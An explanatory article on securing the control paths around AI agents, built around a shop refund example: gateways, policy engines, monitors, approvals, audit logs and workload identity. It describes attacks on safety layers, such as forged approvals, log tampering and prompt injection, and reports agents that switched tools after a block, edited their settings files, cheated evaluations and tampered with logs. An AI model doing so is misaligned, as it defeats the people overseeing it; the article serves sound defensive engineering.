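# Security of AI control paths: authentication between components, network isolation and tamper-resistant audit logs

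## What is an AI control path and what must its security guarantee?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and takes them through tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. Organisations that use agents usually add a safety layer, which is software that checks, limits, stops and records the agent while it runs. The control path consists of the components and connections that carry requests, verdicts, approvals, stop commands and log records between the agent, the safety layer and the people in charge.

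Control-path security deals with attacks on that machinery, such as forged approvals, blocked stop commands and edited logs. Much of the engineering predates AI agents, because designers of shared computers faced a similar problem in the 1970s.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer complains about a faulty order, and the agent concludes that the shop owes £4,800. The shop issues refunds under £500 automatically, but a supervisor must approve anything larger.

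1. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. No money has moved, because a model can only emit text and some other program has to act on it.
2. The gateway, the component through which every tool call must pass, receives the call and holds it. It adds facts that did not come from the model, such as which agent is calling and which customer has logged in.
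3. The policy engine compares the call with written rules and returns a verdict: allow, refuse or ask a person. At £4,800 the verdict is to ask a person.
4. A monitor, meaning a model or rule set that judges whether an action looks harmful, reads the request and the conversation behind it. It finds nothing suspicious.
5. The human approval service shows a supervisor the order, the amount and the reason. The supervisor approves, and the service sends that decision to the gateway.
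6. The gateway releases the call, and the payment tool pays the customer.
7. The log collector receives a record of the request, the verdict, the approval and the payment.

A stop command can enter at any point. It must reach both the gateway, so that no further call goes through, and the machine running the agent. Refusals must also be reported to the agent. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that can hold an agent's actions before they take effect, includes a message to the agent for every refused action, because the agent would otherwise carry on as if the action had happened. In the shop example, the agent would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

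Commercial versions of these parts exist. In March 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, announced a policy engine that attaches to a gateway and evaluates each request before a tool runs (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes rules that check what happened earlier in a session, for instance to require approval before a transfer. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. The same source explains why step 2 matters. A customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but an order quantity comes from the model's own tool call and may be wrong or malicious.

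The safety layer described in *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) divides the work differently. It is designed for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It combines a plugin inside the program that runs the agent with optional separate services that scan suspicious text, police tool calls, watch files for changes and give operators a dashboard.

### Good judgement and intact judgement

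Control-path security concerns only whether the safety layer's judgements arrive, are obeyed and are recorded intact. It does not cover whether those judgements are good, such as whether the monitor would recognise a fraudulent refund or whether £500 is a sensible threshold. Such a system works only if it has both properties, and it can have one without the other.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its example rule, written in AWS's policy language Cedar, permits only amounts below 500. A gateway that enforced this rule correctly would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows, even though nothing in the control path had failed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for governing high-risk AI actions, makes the general point that an enforcement mechanism takes its policy as an input, so neither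 a sound mechanism nor a correct policy guarantees the other.

Agents obey their controls less reliably than the controls' names suggest. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause the agent for a person's approval before a sensitive action. In all five, the pause held back one action but let another from the same step go ahead, so a person's refusal could come too late. In some frameworks, cancel commands and time limits also failed to stop some actions.

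These tests needed no AI model, since the gap lies in how the frameworks schedule work. When Khan let live models drive unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is less clear how much this matters in everyday use, because on a benchmark of realistic customer-service episodes the models made their changes one at a time and the gap had no effect. Khan also concedes that the frameworks only imply the stronger guarantee and never formally promise it, though a supervisor who clicks "reject" will presumably still rely on it.

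How to record agents' actions is also unsettled. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked the public two open questions: how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way, and how an organisation could tie each action back to a human's authorisation.

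### Three requirements from 1972

The standard test for an enforcement mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on a panel's findings about how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel's main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system from within. An agent under someone else's influence is in much the same position because it already has access and can run programs.

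The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The report describes this list as a grid, with a row for each actor and a column for each thing it might act on. In the shop's grid, the entry in the agent's row and the refund tool's column might read "may call; from £500 upwards only with approval". Anderson requires that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

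"Always invoked" means that every route by which the agent could move the shop's money has to run through the gateway. Anderson adds that if the check does not apply to some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements itself. So if a nightly batch job can issue refunds without passing the gateway, the shop has to protect and verify the batch job too. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a scheme for holding agents to provable commitments, states that checking is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that "the agent" has to include the model, the code that drives it and any process they start. If a password for the payment provider is stored on the agent's machine, the agent can use it to bypass the gateway.

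Protection from tampering means that the agent cannot rewrite the £500 rule, change a verdict on its way from the policy engine to the gateway, or mark its own request as approved. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts alteration by hand as well as by program, so the protection must also cover administrators and anyone who has stolen an administrator's password.

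The other two requirements depend on the size requirement, because without it nobody can know that they hold. Anderson had little faith in hired attackers as a substitute, because they can reveal flaws, but when they find none, the system's security is still unknown. In the refund example, the size requirement favours a simple gateway with simple rules. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state so that software can analyse a set of rules mathematically. In an AWS example, the analysis catches a refund rule that no customer could ever satisfy, because it required gold and platinum membership at once. Khan went further with a replacement gate, proving properties of a model of its core and then comparing that model with the working code over 12 million operations, with no divergence. Nobody can do the same for a monitor built on a large language model, which is a reason to let the monitor advise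 and leave enforcement to something simpler.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor would not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and penetration teams had already broken into it.

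### Inside the agent's process or outside it

The weakest place for a rule is the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt relies on the same model that reads untrusted data to enforce its own limits. A customer's message and the shop's refund policy reach the model as one stream of text, and the model may follow a cleverly written message instead of the policy. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied Anderson's criteria to common agent defences and found that rules in the prompt meet none of the criteria.

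A check written in ordinary code inside the program that runs the agent is sturdier, but it still lacks the protection that an operating system gives its own checks. To open a file, an ordinary program must request access from the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which grants or refuses the request. Hardware keeps the program out of the kernel's memory, so a hostile program can make any number of bad requests but cannot rewrite the code that refuses them.

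*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) maps agents onto this arrangement, with the model as the untrusted user, tools as the requests it can make, and the program that runs the agent as the kernel. Many OpenClaw-type agents lack this separation. Their main loop, tools, memory and file access all run with the same privileges, so a check placed among them is part of the program it should restrain. Anything that gains control of that program also controls the check, its settings and its log.

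One of the four agents they attacked, NemoClaw, is OpenClaw with a container and a network filter wrapped around it, so their tests allow a rough comparison of the agent with and without this wrapper. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests alone and 11 with the wrapper. The five attacks that the wrapper stopped targeted the agent's program files, configuration, environment secrets and stored credentials, or fetched arbitrary web addresses. All of these cross the boundary where the wrapper sits. The wrapper did not stop leaks between two users of the same agent, which happen inside that boundary. None of the four agents withstood every test, and log tampering succeeded against three of them. Pirch and colleagues mostly tested default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries.

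Coding agents, which that study left out, show a related weakness. Li and colleagues examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that checks often applied to a single tool rather than the whole process. In all five runs with a live model, Gemini CLI's agent used a different tool to write a file outside its permitted folder. In four of those runs, it did so after the first tool had blocked the write. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, though the experiment did not establish whether the changed settings took effect.

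A plugin inside the agent's process can inspect how the program assembles the model's prompt, which a gateway on tool calls cannot. Li's PRISM uses ten such inspection points without changing OpenClaw's code. But PRISM assumes that the program and the machine it runs on are intact, which is in doubt once an attacker controls the agent. A gateway can still inspect each call before it takes effect and each complete response before it reaches the model, as the design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* does. It seems sensible to use checks inside the process for extra monitoring and to enforce restrictions outside it.

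Moving the check outside is necessary but, as Li and colleagues stress, not sufficient. An outside monitor that is itself a model still reads text the agent wrote. An outside check also covers only what passes through it. *Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where an agent calls its tools sees only the actions the agent declares. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at the boundary of the whole isolated system, which all traffic has to cross.

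### The cryptographic vocabulary

Separate components have to exchange messages, which an attacker could forge, alter or replay. Anderson wrote that the reference monitor concept presupposes reliable identification of users and protected communications, and left both to other techniques. Khan's gate similarly relies on the assumption that a recorded approval came from the operator. Cryptography provides most of the missing protection, and six terms cover the basics.

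A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a hash. NIST's glossary entry *Hash function* requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen output, or two different inputs that yield the same one. If someone edits £4,800 to £48,000 in a stored record, the record no longer matches its original hash.

A hash alone does not show who produced a message, because anyone can compute one. A *message authentication code* adds a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. As IEEE's *Message authentication* describes, the sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that they match. The approval service could protect its message to the gateway this way, but an auditor could not tell which of the two had made a given tag, because both hold the key.

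A *digital signature* removes that ambiguity with a pair of keys. The approval service signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A *certificate* is a signed statement from a trusted issuer that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, normally with an expiry date. It lets the gateway recognise the approval service's key without a prior record of it.

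A genuine approval can do harm if someone records it and sends it again later. The gateway can prevent this by putting a new *nonce*, a value used only once, in each approval request and requiring it in the answer, so that a recorded approval will not release another refund.

Finally, *TLS* (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that secures web connections. It encrypts traffic between two programs, detects changes to it on the way, and normally uses a certificate to prove the server's identity to the client. TLS protects data only while it travels over the connection. Once the approval for £4,800 is stored in a queue or a database, only a signature or authentication code on the approval itself can reveal a later change.

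## Who might attack the safety layer, and how?

The shop's need for each of these protections depends on who is attacking and what they can already reach. Attackers may target the safety layer itself, because whoever controls the policy engine decides every refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore makes verdicts repeatable, so that an auditor can rerun an old request against the recorded rules and check whether the verdict matches. This can expose a corrupted policy engine afterwards, but only if the attacker could not also rewrite the records.

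### Four positions

An outsider on the network has no account at the shop, but can reach some of the connections between components or has obtained a key that opens one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or tokens, which typically work for anyone who holds a copy. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

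A supplier of the model, the monitor, a tool or a software library may be malicious or compromised. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that this attacker can run code on the user's machine, unlike someone who only plants text for the agent to read. A supplier can also wait until users trust a product before making a harmful change to it.

An insider with administrator rights can edit rules, restart services and read keys. Many designs don't account for this attacker. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), for example, assumes that the program running the agent can't be trusted but that the operator's infrastructure can, including the systems that hold its keys. By contrast, *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), written for agents that launch jobs on supercomputers, considers an attacker who takes over the gateway's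 host machine, and treats every control that exists only on that machine as lost. If the shop ran its gateway, policy engine and log on one server, it would lose all of its controls in such an attack.

The agent holds the fourth position, with access because its job requires it. An attacker may steer it through text it reads (prompt injection), or it may cause trouble on its own. Errico and colleagues describe a helpful agent that makes well-formed calls and breaks no policy but tries other routes when blocked, as Gemini CLI's agent did when it switched tools.

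The table applies these positions to the refund example. A gateway "fails open" if it allows an action when it cannot run the check.

| Attacker | Forge a component | Take over or replay a channel | Alter or delete records | Make a control unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | A fake approval service tells the gateway that a supervisor approved £4,800. | A recorded approval, sent again, pays the customer twice. | The record of the payment never reaches the log collector. | A flood of traffic keeps the stop command from reaching the gateway. |
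| Supplier | A doctored monitor passes every refund to one account. | The chat plugin that carries approvals reports a rejection as an approval. | A logging library leaves out refunds to certain accounts. | The vendor's hosted monitor goes offline, and refunds either stop or go out unchecked. |
| Administrator | A private program receives a genuine certificate and approves refunds as the approval service. | An approval for £600 becomes one for £4,800 while it waits in a queue. | The approval and the payment disappear from the log. | The £500 rule is off for one night. |
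| Agent | With a payment key left on its machine, the agent calls the payment tool as if it were the gateway. | The agent presents an old approval for a new refund. | The agent clears a local log that showed five refused attempts. | The agent's requests overload the monitor, and a gateway that fails open pays. |

Every attack in the agent's row relies on the shop leaving it a stored key, a reusable approval, a writable log or a gateway that fails open. The attacks in the administrator's row are harder to eliminate because most of them use access rights that the job requires.

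In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The agencies warn that attackers can impersonate an agent by stealing its key, especially if the organisation never changes the key or shares it among several agents. Detection tools may then miss the impostor, because they look for departures from normal behaviour and the impostor has a trusted name. Attackers could also alter, replay or spoof messages between components.

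One of the guidance's invented scenarios is close to the shop's situation. A company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of rechecking them for each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

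### The confused deputy

Some attacks need no forgery because a legitimate component carries them out. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing file. When a customer named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

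Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given the compiler one to write to it.

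An agent that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds for the shop can be led to misuse its authority, as the compiler was. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen across several agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and a message there contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who made the call, but it cannot tell that a stranger's message prompted it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this can happen without any AI, but describes language models as especially prone to it because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt.

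Common software does little to prevent this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, its sister project LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the operator has authorised the values in a particular call, such as the amount or the destination account. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's default route carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, while a gate with the merchant's own list of accounts refused the same call. The list has to come from outside the model, because otherwise the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too. Developers can add such checks themselves, so the audit's findings about defaults may not apply to every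 system built on these tools.

Confused deputies also leave misleading records. In another Five Eyes scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and nobody reviews its permissions after deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log correctly attributes each action to the trusted agent but doesn't show that an attacker directed it, so the entries look legitimate and delay detection.

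The guidance also describes a hypothetical patching agent with write access across company devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The employee used the agent's administrator rights without having any of their own, so the table's administrator row may include many more people than the actual administrators.

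### A list of nine threats

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a reference model for large organisations by an IBM architect, lists nine threats to the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other. Sorted by attacker position, they are:

- **Supplier:** hidden instructions in a tool's description (tool poisoning), a safe tool server that turns malicious after approval (a "rug pull"), and a compromised model provider.
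- **Outsider on the network:** interception of messages between agents, and replay.
- **Insider:** a legitimate key holder who signs a malicious policy.
- **Agent:** prompt injection, the confused deputy, and behavioural drift, in which an agent under sustained pressure gradually departs from its instructions.

Goujon finds no strong technical countermeasure against a malicious key holder or a compromised model provider. Suppose the person who maintains the shop's rules raises the approval threshold from £500 to £50,000 and signs the new version. The signature is valid, so the gateway enforces the rule. The remaining defence is organisational, with two people required to approve a rule before it takes effect and different people holding the key that signs rules and the key that seals the log. Goujon concedes that an administrator with both keys would defeat the scheme.

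A compromised model provider is similarly hard to defend against because the altered model's proposals still take a permitted form. The model might propose a stream of £499 refunds, each within the rules. Goujon's defence is to check which model version is being served and regularly test it with a fixed set of questions, watching for changes in the answers.

These ratings are one expert's judgement, and the book reports no measurements. The list contains no attack that only makes a control unavailable, although Goujon discusses outages elsewhere. Goujon wants the list to set the minimum scope of quarterly attack exercises, so an organization that tested only these nine threats would never test the last column of the table.

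### How far to treat the agent as an adversary

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes that once a planted instruction works, the attacker chooses every tool call the agent makes. *Airlock* (2026) goes further by assuming that the agent may be hostile from the start, can escape its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and can take over the kernel of its virtual machine. *Airlock* therefore puts the controls in a separate virtual machine. If that machine is also compromised, earlier log entries should survive. An agent that finds a network route around the controls should still have no access to the user's credentials.

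The argument for such pessimism is that agents can be fast, persistent and numerous. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security evaluations, agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, about 1,200 of them in separate sandboxes helped each other over several days, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these models ran with reduced safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a shop's agent would behave this way.

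Outsiders can also steer an agent easily in some cases. Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark in which 15 flagship models attempted an unauthorised action in an average of 19% of trials when an injected request appeared to be part of the task. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models, the kind a shop might choose for routine customer service.

Most recorded harm from agents' own actions, however, involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 incidents in which an agent's action caused harm in real use. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database, and taking high-impact actions that nobody had to confirm. By contrast, among 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injection. Even in the 2026 evaluation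 incidents, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary, while Anthropic's and Google's encountered internet access that should not have been there.

These counts probably understate attacks on the safety layer. Wang and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, so they would have left out a thief who used a stolen key to approve refunds directly. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used broader criteria and found real consequences in 92 records of attacks and 87 records of failures without an adversary. They warn that a catalogue of public disclosures cannot give failure rates. Successful attacks on logs are presumably among the events least likely to appear in such a catalogue.

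Stolen credentials account for a smaller share of break-ins than they used to. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook them as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual data breach study. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) puts software flaws at 31% and stolen credentials at 13%. The study covers corporate breaches in general, but it suggests that the shop should patch its gateway as carefully as it guards its keys.

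Designing for a hostile agent also prevents many accidents. If the agent cannot reach the live payment key, it cannot misuse the key on an attacker's instructions or by mistaking the live shop for a test copy. Wang and colleagues advise keeping production credentials out of an agent's reach. This approach helps less when an action is permitted but wrong, such as a £300 refund to the wrong customer. Asking the user to confirm actions eliminated harm in the replications where Wang and colleagues tried it. However, their simulated user approved only what the task required, and a busy supervisor may be less careful.

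Distrusting the agent does not protect against the other attackers either. Podala Narasimha's design assumes that the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider can be trusted, so an organization that followed it exactly would still be exposed to a supplier who ships a corrupted gateway or an administrator who reconfigures a sound one.

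## How does a component prove its identity?

Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a long random string they include in every request. The receiver looks up the string in a list and treats the sender as the program listed beside it.

This proves only that the sender has a copy of the string. If the approval service's key is also in a backup and on a developer's laptop, anyone who can read either one can approve refunds. If the gateway and the nightly batch job share a key, the payment tool cannot distinguish their calls, and the shop cannot cancel the key for one without cutting off the other. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they tend to be long-lived and hard to replace. Shared keys are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure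 of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on them.

A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A thief who copies a one-year API key at a random time can use it for six months on average if nobody notices. For a one-hour certificate copied with its private key, the average is 30 minutes. The private key is also harder to steal. A component sends its API key with every request, so the key can end up in the receiver's logs. A private key stays on its owner's machine, which sends only signatures made with it.

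This comparison assumes that the thief takes a copy and leaves. An attacker who remains on the monitor's machine can collect each new certificate as it arrives. With hourly certificates, every component must also renew at least 24 times a day, which is practical only with automation.

### Issuing a certificate with SPIRE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, meaning a cryptographic identity that belongs to a running program and not to a person. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. It consists of a central server, which signs certificates, and a helper program on every machine. SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it involves no AI. Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the shop's monitor would get its certificate like this:

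1. An administrator adds an entry to the server's registry. The entry pairs an identity, "the shop's monitor", with the properties that a program must have to receive it, such as a certain user account and file path on a certain machine.
2. The helper starts on the monitor's machine and proves which machine it is running on (node attestation). In Amazon's cloud, it typically sends the server an identity document that AWS supplied to the machine. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the helper a certificate of its own.
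3. The helper uses this certificate to fetch the registry entries for its machine. It requests a certificate for each entry, and the server signs them.
4. The monitor starts and requests its identity over a local connection. The helper learns from the operating system's kernel which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the entries (workload attestation).
5. If the properties match, the helper hands over the monitor's certificate.
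6. Before the certificate expires, the helper replaces it with a new one.

The monitor never needs a password, so its configuration file contains none that could leak. According to Kasselman and colleagues, each renewal is also a chance to recheck the program and its surroundings. Instead of cancelling a certificate, the server can stop renewing it, and the identity soon expires.

The protection depends on how narrowly the entry describes the monitor. If the entry required only a user account, any program under that account could collect the monitor's certificate, including a script an AI agent wrote. An attacker who controls the machine's kernel can defeat step 4 entirely, because the helper relies on information from the kernel. Step 3 limits the damage, because the helper receives only the entries for its own machine. The shop should therefore run the approval service and the AI agent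 on different machines.

### A handshake between gateway and monitor

The gateway and the monitor can use their certificates to connect over mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity during an opening exchange of messages called the handshake. The table shows the handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, when the gateway opens the connection.

| Sender | Message | What it proves |
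|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A greeting with a new random value and its half of a key exchange | Nothing about identity yet. The random value prevents an impostor from replaying an old handshake. |
| Monitor | A greeting with its own random value and the other half of the key exchange | Still nothing about identity, but both ends can now compute a shared secret and encrypt everything that follows. |
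| Monitor | A request for the gateway's certificate | Nothing by itself. Ordinary web connections usually leave this message out. |
| Monitor | Its certificate | The issuer assigned this public key to the monitor. Anyone could have copied the certificate, so the sender may still be an impostor. |
| Monitor | A signature over the handshake so far | The sender holds the matching private key and is using it now, because the signature covers the gateway's new random value. |
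| Monitor | A closing code that it computes from the shared secret | The sender has the same secret as the gateway, and nobody altered the earlier messages. |
| Gateway | Its own certificate, signature and closing code | The same facts about the gateway. |

Each end must also check that the certificate comes from an accepted issuer, is still valid and carries the expected name. The name check is easy to overlook, but if all the shop's programs hold certificates from one issuer, a gateway that skips this check would let the AI agent pose as the monitor.

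### What vouches for a program at the start

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the identity check before it, and a new program has no credential with which to pass that check. SPIRE solves this bootstrap problem by relying on something that can already identify the machine. In the steps above, that was the cloud provider, but it could also be a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip that holds a private key, or Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines and gives them tokens.

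Where none of these exists, an administrator can install the helper with a join token, a secret that works only once. If a thief used the token first, the genuine helper would fail to connect, which should at least alert the administrator. The helper also checks the server's identity, using a preinstalled set of certificates.

Each of these methods requires the shop to trust the cloud provider, the chip's manufacturer or the person who installed the helper. An attacker who took over the shop's cloud account could probably start a machine that matched the monitor's entry. The checks also identify only the machine and process making the request. To find out whether the process is running the approved code, the shop needs hardware attestation, a separate technique.

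The registry needs as much protection as the keys, because an administrator could register their own program as the approval service. As with policy rules, the shop can require a second person to approve each change to the registry. The gateway also needs its own rule that only the approval service may send approvals, because a registry entry identifies a program but doesn't give it any permissions.

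### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Agents complicate this system because they are easy to clone and can start other agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of a model can run it in many places at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can guarantee a single instance. They say workload identity can tell thousands of running copies apart, but in SPIRE this depends on the registry. If the shop ran 50 copies of its customer-service agent under one entry, they would all share one identity, and a log that recorded only the identity could not show which copy issued a refund. The shop would need an entry for each copy or an instance number in each log record.

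When an agent starts a second agent inside its own process, the two share an identity. They also share one if the second agent runs in a separate process that matches the parent's entry. A helper agent that should only read invoices could then issue refunds because its parent can. Giving the second agent its own entry, with fewer permissions, prevents this. Separate entries do not settle how authority should pass along a chain of agents, which requires signed messages.

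The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on the assumption that existing tools can handle most of this. By September 2026, its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Adoption makes the draft a starting point for the group's work, not a standard.

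The draft treats an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and its tools until the task ends. It defines no new protocol. Every agent gets exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential that expires. The agent then authenticates with mutual TLS or signed messages. One rule is specific to AI. The code around the language model must hold the credentials and keep them inaccessible to the model, because an injected prompt could cause the model to reveal them.

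The March 2026 version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues made attestation a separate layer and compared it to the identity check when a person opens an account. The July version makes these checks part of issuing credentials and lets each organisation choose the evidence. An organisation could therefore follow the draft and still check very little before it issues a certificate.

Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, argues in *Assembly Required* that the field's problem is an "assembly gap", not a shortage of standards. As evidence, Lombardo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs connect with workload identities instead of fixed keys. Lombardo also concedes that the standards have some gaps. For example, the existing standard for asking a person's permission does not suit an agent that needs approval in the middle of a task.

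Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles. They write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". An agent may respond differently when given the same input twice, so a credential that establishes what the agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

The two camps are closer on authentication than this suggests. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines, and rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE ready for production. Their main concerns are gaps in other areas, such as checking an agent's intent and tracing responsibility through chains of agents.

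Their point about behaviour also sets a demanding standard for a credential. A supervisor's login does not guarantee good judgement either, so the shop uses spending limits and reviews. The IETF approach looks sufficient for the gateway, the monitor and the approval service, which have fixed jobs. For an agent, it establishes only which program is calling. A prompt injection can change everything the agent does without changing its certificate, so the policy engine and the monitor still have to judge each action.

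Members of the working group had doubts about the draft before they adopted it. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a June 2026 meeting, records one supporter's complaint that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". The supporter was also unsure whether WIMSE's methods could stand alone or needed OAuth, the standard that lets users grant programs limited access to their accounts. Richer, who chaired the discussion, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload, since the draft should cover only the agents that do.

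### When someone steals the issuer's key

A thief who steals one component's key can pose as that component, but a thief who steals the issuer's signing key can create a valid certificate for any component, including the approval service. Short certificate lifetimes don't protect against theft of the signing key, because the thief can sign a new certificate whenever the old one expires.

In May and June 2023, for example, a hacking group with links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own login tokens, which Microsoft's email servers accepted as proof that a user had logged in. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

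The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft still replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service without properly updating its token-checking software to distinguish them. Business email systems therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Without this second mistake, the intruders could not have used the key against the State Department or any other business customer.

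The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access on 15 June, and a custom alert also indicated an intrusion the next day. That alert relied on a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected ordinary causes, such as stolen passwords, and did not find until 26 June that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo explains that attacks with a stolen signing key are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate.

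By early July 2023, Microsoft had revoked the key, corrected the faulty check, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Board completed its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out.

One defence is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them internally, so the key never has to enter the server's ordinary memory. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud providers, requires hardware protection for signing keys in all systems of moderate risk or above, and HSMs for high-risk ones. An attacker who takes over the issuing server may still be able to make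 the HSM sign forged certificates, but only until the operator regains control of the server. A copied key would keep working until every receiver rejected it.

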